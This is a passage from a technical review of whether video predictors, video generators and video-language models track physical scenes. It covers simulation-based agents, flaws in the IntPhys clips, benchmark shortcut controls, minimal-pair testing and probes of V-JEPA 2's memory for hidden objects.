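A system can also track a scene outside its network. In the shell game, a model could write down the ball's position after each swap and read the answer off the last line. Questions about collisions or flowing water require more than a list of positions, because the system has to work out what happens next.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, built an agent that makes a small simulation of each video and runs experiments in it. The agent is an ordinary model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which calls other programs. It first decides which objects matter to the questions. Separate neural networks outline those objects, estimate their shapes and follow them through the clip. The agent then chooses a kind of physics for each object, such as rigid body, cloth or fluid, and looks for the physical parameters θ that best reproduce what the video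 shows:

θ* = argmin D(simulated motion with θ, observed motion),

where D measures the mismatch. The search draws many candidate values, simulates each one, keeps those with the smallest mismatch and draws new candidates around them. If the mismatch persists, the agent can change its assumptions, for example by treating a ball as soft when it had assumed it was rigid.

Once the simulation is good enough, the agent stops changing it and uses it to answer the questions. To find out what would have happened in a billiards clip without the brown ball, it deletes the ball, runs the simulation again and checks which collisions occur. *PhysMind* (2026), an earlier system, also built one simulation per video and reused it across questions.

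Zeng and colleagues tested their agent on 1,000 videos from CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated clips of colliding objects. Each question has several options, and the table shows the percentage of questions for which a system judged every option correctly.

| System | Causes of events | What happens next | What if an object were removed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
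| Gemini 3 Flash, question only | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the video | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with eight frames | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 | 80.8 |

On 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars, the simulator more than doubled Gemini's score without any training on the task. The agent answered 43 questions correctly, compared with 20 for Gemini alone and 26 for GPT-5.5. On ContPhy, a collection of clips of ropes, cloth, fluids and soft balls, the agent's lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller, at 70.6% to 67.0%. GPT-5.5 did better on ContPhy's questions about altered scenes, scoring 69.5% to the agent's 63.0% with eight frames and no simulator. An outside engine therefore helps a weaker model a lot but does not always put it ahead of a stronger one.

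### State kept as text behind a video generator

*StateCraft* (Venturoli, Savov et al., 2026) applied the same idea to a video generator that imitates a computer's file manager, producing each new screen in response to clicks and keystrokes. This is difficult because an action can change something off screen. If the user deletes a file from a folder and later opens the Trash, the file should be there.

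StateCraft keeps a written record M of the folders and their contents. After each action, a small language model that receives no pixels predicts the next view and a list of changes Δ, and the system updates the record:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ⊕ Δₜ.

The video generator then draws the next frame from the previous frames, the action and the text describing the current view. In the general form of a world model, the language model supplies the update f and the generator supplies the view g.

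To test StateCraft's memory, Venturoli and colleagues had it enter a folder, wander elsewhere and come back. They scored the similarity of the two views on a scale where identical images get 1 and two plausible but unrelated folders get about 0.5. StateCraft stayed near 0.9 even after 512 actions, while most earlier methods scored between 0.5 and 0.6. They also edited the system's written record to contradict what had been on screen. The pictures followed the record in 81% of cases, but in only 48% when the edit added a new item to an empty space. This kind of intervention could show whether a network uses its state, and it is easy with a written record because the experimenter knows exactly which entry to change.

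### Does a written record remove the need for a learned model?

Written state depends on correct perception, because a simulator that contains the wrong object will give precise but wrong answers. Supporters of learned physical models can point to Zeng and colleagues' own results, in which accuracy on 100 CLEVRER scenes fell from 82.3% to 70.1% when the system lost the component that matches object names in a question to objects in the simulation.

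Perception was not the main obstacle, however. On the same 100 scenes, Gemini scored 35.4% with the video alone, 42.1% when given the outlines, tracks and shapes as well, and 75.4% when allowed to build and run a simulation once. On questions about removed objects, it scored 9.7% even with the tracks, no better than guessing, and 70.8% with the simulation. Gemini had a good description of the state but could not work out what would follow from it. The objection about perception also applies to a learned internal model, which has to get its information from the same pixels.

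Coverage is a more serious problem. Zeng and colleagues' engine handles only the materials its programmers wrote equations for, and StateCraft works from a fixed list of the kinds of thing a file manager contains. Venturoli and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with errors that build up in the record. They also tested a simulated apartment in which a switch changes the light in an out-of-view room. The generator drew the right lighting far more often than a version without the state, but the experimenters supplied the state themselves. Nobody has equations or lists that cover everything that can happen in a kitchen, and a network that learned from video would not need them.

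These systems show that the state of a scene can be stored outside the network that produces the words. They still contain a world model, since a physics engine has both a state and a rule for updating it, but people wrote the rule.

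## Two readings of what predicting video teaches a network

A physics engine follows rules that people wrote, whereas a network trained to predict video might work out such rules by itself. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Optimists say a network must keep track of the scene to predict video well, so a good video predictor or generator must contain something like a world model. Sceptics say a network has easier ways to lower its prediction error than tracking the scene. The two sides often cite the same networks and test scores.

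### The optimistic reading

Optimists build on the argument about the glued lid, which shows that keeping track of a scene can lower prediction error. They can add that a rule takes less space to store than the cases it covers. In the five-swap shell game, a rule with nine entries replaces a table of 729 games. Natural video varies far more than shell games do, so a network of limited size should gain even more by storing rules.

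The best-known evidence for this view comes from Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They studied V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which had no special training in physics. They measured its surprise at time t in a new clip x as

Sₜ = ‖ P(E(x from t to t + C)) − E′(x from t to t + C + M) ‖₁.

E, P and E′ are the same three networks as in V-JEPA 2's training loss. E processes C frames, and P estimates the features of M later frames. On IntPhys, which contains matched possible and impossible clips, Garrido and colleagues used a window of 16 frames, or about two seconds, and moved it forward two frames at a time. They averaged Sₜ over each clip and counted the network as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average.

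The matched pairs are essential because a clip's content affects the model's surprise more than a physical violation does. In the IntPhys clips that test object permanence, average surprise was 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller difference than the typical variation between clips.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 66% on GRASP, which uses rendered clips to cover ten physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed clips. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two video-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured VideoMAEv2's surprise by its pixel error. They gave the video-language models both clips, told them that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. All three systems scored only slightly above untrained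 networks. Gemini did not pick a clip in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as wrong answers.

V-JEPA's result largely held with smaller networks and less training footage. A network with 115 million parameters scored over 85% on IntPhys, and one trained on 128 hours of distinct footage scored over 70%. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire this understanding by predicting features, without the built-in "core knowledge" of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants. They also report that V-JEPA was near chance on violations involving interactions between two objects, such as collisions, and suggest that its training videos contain too few of these events.

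The comparison with video-language models is weaker than the one with VideoMAEv2 because both the system and the test differ. A model's answers can also be less accurate than its features would allow, as happened on Kim and colleagues' questions about speed. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best score for each physical principle, so their figures show V-JEPA's best-case performance.

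Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, make the optimistic case for video generators. They report that Google's Veo 3 can solve many tasks it was not explicitly trained for, such as outlining objects, simulating tool use and solving mazes. They compare this with language models, which acquired general skills from one simple objective and a huge amount of text. To solve a maze, a generator has to draw a path that avoids the walls throughout the clip, which we would expect it to be able to do if it kept an internal record of the scene. But web-scale training data may contain similar footage, even of tasks the model was not explicitly trained for.

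### How error can fall without tracking

Copying is the simplest alternative to tracking, and it works well because most of a scene looks the same half a second later. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compares copying with AVJ-WM, a world model that predicts the features of the next half second of video. After training on about 400,000 hours of footage, counting repeats, AVJ-WM had 26% lower error on 978 held-out clips than repeating the last half second unchanged. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every detail of a video, but copying is still a strong baseline.

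The same experiment shows that a long memory rarely helps in predicting ordinary video. Only 1.3 to 1.5% of the half-second pieces returned to a view that had last appeared more than ten seconds earlier. On those pieces, access to the whole history instead of the last ten seconds lowered AVJ-WM's error by 3.5%, compared with 0.5% on views that had appeared recently. So the network learned to use older information, as optimists would expect, but those pieces are so rare that this barely lowers the average error that training minimises.

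A network can also average over possible futures. Suppose a hand pushes a box to the edge of a table and lets go. In half of the training clips that look like this the box stays (y = 0), and in the other half it falls (y = 1). If the network's record does not distinguish the two groups, it has to make one prediction p for both, and its expected squared error is

½ (0 − p)² + ½ (1 − p)² = ¼ + (p − ½)².

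The best choice is p = ½, a half-fallen box that appears in none of the clips. With absolute error, which V-JEPA uses, the expected error is ½ for every p between 0 and 1, so minimizing the loss does not determine p.

Video generators avoid the half-fallen box because they produce one sample future instead of an average. That future may look natural and still be wrong for the scene. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the coherence of a video from the consistency of the world it depicts. A video is coherent if neighbouring frames differ by no more than a small tolerance. The world it depicts is consistent if all the frames could have come from a single course of events that obeys physical constraints. For example, a video of a ball slowly shrinking to nothing can be coherent even though the world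 it depicts is inconsistent.

An early experiment on generators supported the sceptics. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained generators on simulated two-dimensional clips of moving and colliding shapes that followed exactly known laws. The generators were almost perfect on new clips within the range of the training data. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but the generators failed outside the training range. Their output there resembled the closest training example, with closeness depending most on colour, then size, speed and shape. Because the experiment used only simulated shapes, it shows what this kind of training can teach but does not measure current generators.

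### A flaw in the original IntPhys clips

Garrido and colleagues' 98% needs a correction because Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a shortcut in the original IntPhys clips. IntPhys shows one object becoming two behind a screen by joining the beginning of one rendered clip to the end of another. Each rendering has its own faint noise, one or two grey levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. When a screen covers the event, this change comes seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything odd.

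Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a detector that finds the frame where two matched clips diverge and labels the clip whose static background changes more at that frame as impossible. The detector doesn't model objects or motion, yet it was right on 99.8% of 6,480 pairs. They then repaired the clips by making the noise continuous across the join and tested several networks again. In the table, the letters after V-JEPA 2 give the encoder's size, and the scores are percentages of pairs.

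| System | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | InfLevel-lab, continuity of hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | 99.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| V-JEPA 2-H | 87.3 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| V-JEPA 2-g | 64.3 | 64.7 | 45.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1-G | 92.4 | 64.6 | 80.6 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 65.6 |

They did not rescore the V-JEPA network that Garrido and colleagues had used, so how much of its 98% would remain is unknown, but three of the four networks fell by 18 to 29 points, which suggests that it would lose a large part. The remaining accuracy is still well above chance. V-JEPA 2-H reached 83% on repaired clips in which an object jumps from one place to another, but only 53% on those in which it changes shape. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 80.6% on InfLevel-lab, which rendering noise cannot explain because the clips are filmed. Every network was at chance on InfLevel-lab's tests of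 solidity and gravity.

The flaw also affects research on the internals of these networks. Joseph and colleagues trained probes on the original IntPhys clips, so their probes may have partly detected the change in noise. One safeguard, proposed in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), is to score whether a network's prediction error is concentrated at the place and time of the violation. On the original clips, AVJ-WM's error jumped at the joins and not at the physical event.

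Repairing the clips does not guarantee that surprise measures physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests V-JEPA 2 on rendered clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In one version the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other it keeps falling. Physically, the ball can stop only on the platform and keep falling only through the opening. The model processed the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the features of the rest. Over 256 variations of the scene, its average error was higher for the stopping ball in both settings, so surprise ranked the clips correctly over the opening and wrongly over the platform. Surprise depended on the ball's motion, regardless of whether anything was there to stop it.

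### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder collection built by several of the researchers behind the V-JEPA result. It tests four principles: objects keep existing, keep their form, move without jumps and do not pass through one another. The 1,416 clips last about ten seconds each and have realistic lighting. In many of them, a moving camera takes the object out of view and brings it back.

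The clips come in sets of four. A ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the bricks, and rolling straight on is possible only without them, so a network cannot score well by preferring one kind of motion. The test with the platform and the opening uses the same logic.

For a human baseline, Bordes and colleagues had three people rate the plausibility of each clip from 1 to 4, after watching ten possible clips. The majority verdict was right on 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a second set whose answers are not public. The best systems of 2025 scored close to chance on the main set, with 57.5% for V-JEPA 2 and 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each the best of several runs.

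By November 2026 the scores of the two kinds of system had diverged. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and their own networks scored between 47 and 54%, which is consistent with guessing on 506 pairs. They also cite scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. These two models judged clips one at a time, which is harder than choosing within a pair. GPT-6 Astra's score is more than halfway from chance to the human score.

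This result is awkward for both sides, because the predictors on which optimists based their case fail while systems that answer in words do fairly well. The predictors' internal features may still contain more than their surprise shows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that trained probes read the answer from video generators and video encoders with roughly 55 to 68% accuracy. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) finds that the ranking of networks changes with the type of probe. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon do not show how these models reach their answers.

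A high score on IntPhys 2 may not require tracking objects. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, reached 93.3% with networks trained mostly on still images and never on video. They turned each frame into a list of numbers, followed how the list changed from frame to frame, and labelled the clip with the more irregular path as impossible. They call the link between smoothness and physics "purely statistical" and do not argue that the networks represent physics. They also compared their signal with recordings of people's brain activity. While an object was behind a screen, the human signal stayed high, as it would if people were keeping track of the object, but the networks' signal fell almost to zero. If the rule-breaking event happens out of sight, the visible frames need not be any less smooth, so the 93.3% may mean that IntPhys 2 has a shortcut of its own.

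### Where the two readings predict different results

The box at the edge of the table shows which clips can separate the two views. Suppose it is an empty cardboard box 20 centimetres long, which falls once more than 10 centimetres stick out because its middle is no longer over the table. One network tracks how far the box sticks out and applies this rule, while the other predicts whatever happened in the most similar training clips.

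If 3 centimetres of the box stick out, both networks predict that it will stay, and if 17 stick out, both predict that it will fall. Most training and test clips are like this, so a high average score is compatible with either view.

The two networks' predictions differ near the tipping point. The box stays with 9.5 centimetres over the edge and falls with 10.5, but the two pictures are nearly identical. The tracking network gives a different answer for each picture, while the network that relies on resemblance gives much the same answer, or the same blurred prediction, for both.

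Suppose someone puts a cereal packet in front of the table's edge before the hand lets go of the box. Earlier frames showed how far the box sticks out, but the last frames don't. The tracking network still represents that distance, while the other network can only predict what usually happens to boxes hidden this way.

In an unfamiliar case, the clip first shows a steel weight as heavy as the box being fixed inside the box's outer end. The balance point is now 5 centimetres from that end, so a box with 8 centimetres over the edge will fall, although every similar-looking box in the training data stayed up.

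The disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes down to five questions:

1. Does a network keep a definite record of an object that has gone out of view? IntPhys scores cannot settle this, because in the experiments of *Tracking Is Not Permanence* retraining V-JEPA 2's predictor raised its score whether or not the training taught it about objects inside closed boxes.
2. When the outcome depends on a small physical difference, such as one centimetre of overhang, does the prediction change with it?
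3. Does a network represent one layout of the scene that stays the same as the camera moves, or does it process each view separately?
4. If a probe can read a fact from a network's activations, does the network use that fact? Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 encodes the direction of motion almost entirely apart from whatever separates possible from impossible clips, which is not what a single shared record of state would look like.
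5. In a video-language model, do the words depend on such a record, or could the model give the same answers without it?

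## How a model can answer correctly without tracking the scene, and how tests rule this out

A video-language model can often answer a question about a clip without tracking what happens in it. "How tall is the refrigerator?" has much the same answer in every kitchen, and one frame is enough to show that a man is holding a jar. A high score is evidence of tracking only if the test's designers have ruled out such shortcuts. Most shortcuts have a control, often a second run in which the experimenter withholds information that tracking requires and checks whether the score falls.

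| Shortcut | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Giving the usual height of a refrigerator | Text-only baseline: ask the question without the video |
| Answer frequencies | Answering "2" to every counting question | Train a text-only model on some of the test's questions and score it on the rest |
| Wording of the options | Choosing the only option that sounds specific | Show the options alone, or write matched distractors |
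| One telling frame | Inferring "opens the jar" from a hand on the lid | Single-frame input |
| Frames without their order | Answering "Did the man wash the cup?" from any frame at the sink | Shuffled frames |
| An object's distinctive look | Finding the ball's cup by a scratch on it | Identical objects |

If a model scores as well on shuffled frames as on ordered ones, the questions probably did not depend on the order of events. A drop in score after shuffling is weaker evidence that the model tracks the scene, because it may do worse simply because shuffled footage is unlike its training data. Tests with identical objects rule out shortcuts only if no other cue reveals which object is which.

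Matched distractors are wrong options that a shortcut would favour. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes 320 questions about videos that last 15 minutes on average. The full video determines the correct answer to each question, but a restricted view, such as the question alone or one striking moment, makes a particular wrong option plausible. A model that relies on the restricted view will tend to choose that option, so its mistakes show which shortcut it took.

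### How many tests have shortcuts

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, ran controls of this kind on 115 multiple-choice video tests, using up to 300 questions from each. If c is the score from guessing and a is any method that does without the video or uses a degraded version of it, a test's weakness is

E = max score(a) − c, taken over all the methods a.

If a model scores s, the part of its score that no tested shortcut explains is s − c − E. For example, if guessing scores 25%, the best shortcut 45% and the model 60%, then E is 20 points and 15 points remain. Song and colleagues counted a test as broken if a shortcut came within five points of a reference score, usually that of Gemini 3.5 Flash given 32 frames of the video.

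The answer options alone broke 17 of the 115 tests. Adding the question text broke 13 more, and adding the other questions in the same test broke another 5. A single frame, or written captions of the frames, broke 27 more. Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the clip, broke another 15, which left 38 intact. Some of the broken tests do not leak their answers but are so hard that the reference model scored near chance. Frame order mattered little in many of the others. On 51 tests, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were out of order.

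Text alone was enough to undermine 34% of the tests released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% of those released up to 2024. Song and colleagues point out that language models now write or refine many test questions, which can make it possible to work out the answers from the text.

They also collected 840 hard questions that had resisted the shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% of them correctly with tools for inspecting the video, and 18.7% without the video. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 9.5% with the video and 1.4% without, partly because Song and colleagues had used it to filter the questions. They threw out any it could answer from text or a single frame, which made the test harder for it than for other models.

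### Training on the test set

A text-only baseline measures what a model can already guess. It misses patterns that a model could pick up from similar questions, such as which answers are common. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, propose a procedure that designers can run before they release a test:

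1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. Split the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
3. Train a text-only language model on four of the folds, including their correct answers.
4. Score it on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
5. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one, and average the scores.
6. Subtract the score that the same model got before any of this training.

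The result is how much a model gains from learning the test's own regularities. The procedure also scores each question separately, so designers can find the questions that are easiest to answer without the video and rewrite or drop them.

Brown and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-7B on VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about the layout of filmed rooms. The model's score without video rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. The regularities are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and dishwashers vary so little in size that their usual size is a good answer in any room.

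A random split may put some questions about a room in training and others in the held-out fold. The text model could then learn facts about that room instead of general patterns. To check this, Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about each room in the same fold. The text model's gain fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned carries over to new rooms. The score of a simpler diagnostic, a random forest using hand-written features such as an object's average size, fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly on questions about the order in which objects appear.

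Shortcuts like these can look like progress in spatial understanding. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video-language model, on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%), so text alone could account for nearly all of the improvement.

A small gain from a text-only diagnostic does not show that a test is free of shortcuts. Brown and colleagues warn that the gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger diagnostic might find more. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about images, the gain was −0.7 points, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, probably from knowledge it already had. A text-only diagnostic also cannot detect shortcuts that rely on a small part of the picture,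 such as answering from the colour of the wall alone.

Hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. On the remaining questions, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 48.7% with video and 32.0% without it, a gap of 16.7 points, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions were removed. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the diagnostic on the reduced set, and they note that removing questions can create new patterns in the answers.

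### Minimal pairs

A designer can also build a test in which shortcuts do not help, instead of measuring their effect and subtracting it. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) collects about 55,000 multiple-choice examples from nine sources, including first-person video, robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics. Each video is paired with a nearly identical video that has the same question but the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

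Kim and colleagues use pairs of the same kind in training. One pair consists of a clip of a hand closing a rice cooker and the same clip played backwards. The question is "What is the person doing in the video?", and the options are closing and opening the cooker. Both versions contain the same kitchen, hand and frames, so a model can't identify the correct answer from these alone.

Pair scoring changes what guessing is worth. With two options, a model that guesses independently on each video gets both right with probability ½ × ½ = 25%. A model that always answers "opening" gets one video of each pair right, so it scores 50% on videos and 0% on pairs. More generally, let v be the share of videos answered correctly, p the share of pairs with both right, and q the share with exactly one right. Then

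v = p + q/2, and so p = v − q/2.

A model that answers correctly on 60% of videos can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 20%, if its mistakes all fall in different pairs, to 60%, if they come two to a pair. Independent mistakes would give 36%. Accuracy on individual videos doesn't show this difference, which matters because some models repeat their answer when the video changes. When Kim and colleagues changed the speed of clips, a model with ordinary training on captions and questions repeated its answer 89% of the time.

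The table gives pair accuracy on Krojer and colleagues' test. They reported the 2025 figures. The 2026 figures come from Kim and colleagues, who ran each model on 32 frames per clip.

| System | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 92.9 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4 and 8 billion parameters (2026) | 58.1 |
| PLM-8B (2026) | 49.0 |
| Molmo2-4B (2026) | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2026) | 41.8 |
| Best open model in 2025 | 40.2 |
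| Independent guessing | 25.0 |

The best open score has risen by 18 points but is still far below the human one. About 6% of the training examples for V-JEPA-LM, Kim and colleagues' video-language model, were questions whose answers depend on an edit to the clip, such as playing it backwards, and some asked whether a simulated event was possible. Part of the model's lead may therefore come from practice with this kind of question. Kim and colleagues did check that their own new test questions needed motion. The model scored about 95% on them, but only about 38% when one frame was repeated throughout the clip, where guessing gives 33%.

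The scores in the table all belong to open models of modest size. *TimeBlind* (2026) also tests larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on paired videos that have the same static content and differ only in timing. The best model told the two videos apart in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. Newer models have struggled with pairs of still pictures. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) shows chain reactions of balls, ramps and dominoes in which a small change, such as a slightly heavier counterweight, decides whether one person in the scene survives. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about that person in at most 75% of pictures, and they predicted everybody's fate correctly in both pictures of a pair at most 40% of the time.

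Testing on pairs of videos rules out every shortcut based on what the two videos share, but not shortcuts based on how they differ. IntPhys also used matched clips, and a detector that measured only rendering noise told them apart almost perfectly. Punzo and colleagues trained classifiers on V-JEPA's features to pick out implausible events in the intuitive-physics part of Krojer and colleagues' test, and the classifiers were correct on 95.0% of pairs. The features may represent physics well, or the classifiers may have found some visible sign that a clip had been altered.

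A model may answer correctly on even a clean pair without tracking the scene. To tell whether someone is opening or closing the rice cooker, it can compare the first frame with the last and ignore everything between. This doesn't work in the shell game, where the cups look identical and the model has to follow the one hiding the ball.

### Similar scores, different answers

Another test checks whether a system makes the same mistakes as people. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Physion, a set of simulated scenes of rolling balls, toppling towers and falling dominoes. The viewer watches the first second and a half of a clip, then predicts whether two marked objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each of the 1,200 test clips.

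Li and colleagues compared them with V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, three encoders of the same size. DINOv2 learned from still images, and none of the three is a video-language model. For each encoder, the researchers trained eight small classifiers on its features from about 8,000 other clips, starting each classifier from a different random point.

V-JEPA 2 was right on 73.2% of clips and people on 74.2%, but the majority answers of the two groups differed on 26.4% of clips. When Li and colleagues split the human raters into two halves and compared their majority answers, the halves differed on only 4.8%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

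κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is about 49%, so 73.6% agreement between V-JEPA 2 and people gives κ ≈ 0.48, and 95.2% agreement between the two halves gives κ ≈ 0.91.

The contrast between 4.8% and 26.4% is real but smaller than it looks, because each half contains about fifty people and a majority vote removes most of their individual noise. Two single people would disagree more than 4.8% of the time. Two systems that were right about 73% and 74% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would disagree on roughly 39% of clips. V-JEPA 2 and people disagree on 26.4%, so they share many mistakes.

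The differences between V-JEPA 2 and people follow a pattern, though. V-JEPA 2 scored 11.8 points higher than people on scenes with linked objects and 10.5 points lower on dominoes, where the outcome depends on a chain of later events. On the clips that most people got wrong, people were right 30.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2 was right 50.4% of the time, which is chance. A system that simulated the scene as people do, with the same biases, should have gotten the same clips wrong. DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, still reached 66.9%, so a classifier can score well above chance on this test using features that carry no motion information.

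Li and colleagues conclude that the encoders probably rely more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. Their evidence is that disagreement with people was only 10.5% when the objects were already touching at the cut-off, but 26.8% when the viewer had to predict. Facts about the unseen outcome, such as when contact occurs, also predicted the disagreements better than facts about the visible part did. They concede that this last result is only suggestive, because those facts are tied to the correct answer by design.

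People get a quarter of these clips wrong, so a network that tracked the objects more accurately than people would also disagree with them. Making different mistakes from people is therefore not evidence that a network has no record of the scene. The comparison does show that equal accuracy is poor evidence of a shared method.

### What a perfect score would leave open

Even if a model passes every control in the table and gets nearly every minimal pair right, that excludes only the shortcuts that somebody tested, as Song and colleagues say of their own margin. More detailed questions narrow the possibilities. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) describes a test that asks what happened in a physical event, when it happened and where in the picture, since a model can name an event correctly without having located it. A model is much less likely to get all three right by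 luck, but it could still do so with a sufficiently rich set of learned associations.

The score also reflects the whole system, including any tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 19.8 points higher on Song and colleagues' hard questions when it had tools for choosing, cropping and enlarging frames. If such a system passed a tracking test, its record of the scene might be in the network, in notes it wrote or in the output of a program. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system can hold the answer without using it, as with Kim and colleagues' speed questions.

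A model's behaviour also doesn't show when it works out the answer. In the shell game, a video-language model may receive the whole clip before it reads the question. It could update the ball's position after every swap, or it could store no position and trace the cups back through the frames once it is asked where the ball is. Both methods give the right answer in every game, however many swaps there are, and no control on the input separates them. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the network's activations encode the ball's position before the question arrives.

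## Do models keep track of objects they cannot see?

To find the ball in a shell game, a viewer has to follow the visible cups, expect the ball to still exist under its cup, and update the ball's position whenever that cup moves. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. If it follows every cup but keeps no record of the ball, it can only guess. If it expects the ball to stay where it disappeared, it will go wrong at the first swap that moves the ball.

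### A probe for hidden objects

A video predictor can't say where a ball is, but it does produce an estimate for every hidden part of a clip, and an experimenter can check whether that estimate contains the ball. Xie and Alanwar did this with V-JEPA 2 in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (October 2026). They call their method a belief probe, although it measures only what the network predicts. It has five steps:

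1. Render two clips of a ball rolling along a row at constant speed. The clips are identical up to a certain moment, after which the ball keeps rolling in one clip and vanishes in the other.
2. From that moment on, delete the strip along which the ball would roll. What remains of the two clips is identical and shows the ball for about half a second. Give it to the encoder.
3. Let the predictor estimate the features of the missing strip. Call this estimate ẑ.
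4. Run the encoder on both complete clips to get the features that the strip has with the ball, z_present, and without it, z_absent.
5. Check which of the two is nearer to ẑ.

Xie and Alanwar repeated this in 60 scenes, separately for each 0.27 seconds of video, without retraining the network. Their main measure is the share of scenes in which ẑ was nearer to z_present. Because a choice between two options hides how close the call was, they also computed a signed distance:

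e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁.

The value e is positive when the estimate is nearer to the clip with the ball. If the two references are 10 units apart, and the estimate is 9 units from "absent" and 8 from "present", then e = 0.1.

The network's estimate could resemble a ball even if the clip never showed one, so the probe needs controls. In one control, the experimenters delete the same strip from a clip that never contained a ball. In another, the ball rolls out of the frame as the strip disappears, to test whether the network merely expects a ball somewhere in the scene. Xie and Alanwar also scored a copy of the last visible view, which is what a system would produce if it froze the scene.

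V-JEPA 2-H's estimate was nearer to the clip with the ball in 92% of scenes during the first 0.27 seconds and in none during the next 0.27. In that second interval, the smaller V-JEPA 2-L also fell to 0% and the larger V-JEPA 2-g fell to 17%, so a larger model did not prevent the drop. V-JEPA 2-H did better when the ball had stopped rolling before it disappeared. From about half a second on, its estimate contained the ball in 41% of scenes on average. The control stayed at or below 7%, but copying the last view would have scored 97 to 98%.

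The encoder's features still contained information about the hidden ball. A linear probe on them detected a visible ball every time. When a box closed over the ball and moved on, a probe could tell from the box's features whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. Xie and Alanwar then applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's estimate of what an opening box would reveal. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for half a second, and in none after longer delays. However, the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so the tokens for the closed box can draw on frames in which the ball was visible. Its score therefore shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that the encoder carries it forward from moment to moment.

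The predictor also keeps some information about the ball. For the moving ball, e fell from +0.014 to −0.030, a small change that was enough to turn 92% into 0%, but it stayed above the −0.094 of the control without a ball. A new probe, trained on the predictor's estimates, could tell scenes that had contained a ball from scenes that had not with at least 99% accuracy. "Lost within 0.3 seconds" therefore means that the estimate for the strip looks more like an empty strip than like a strip with a ball in it.

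### Conditions under which the object lasts longer

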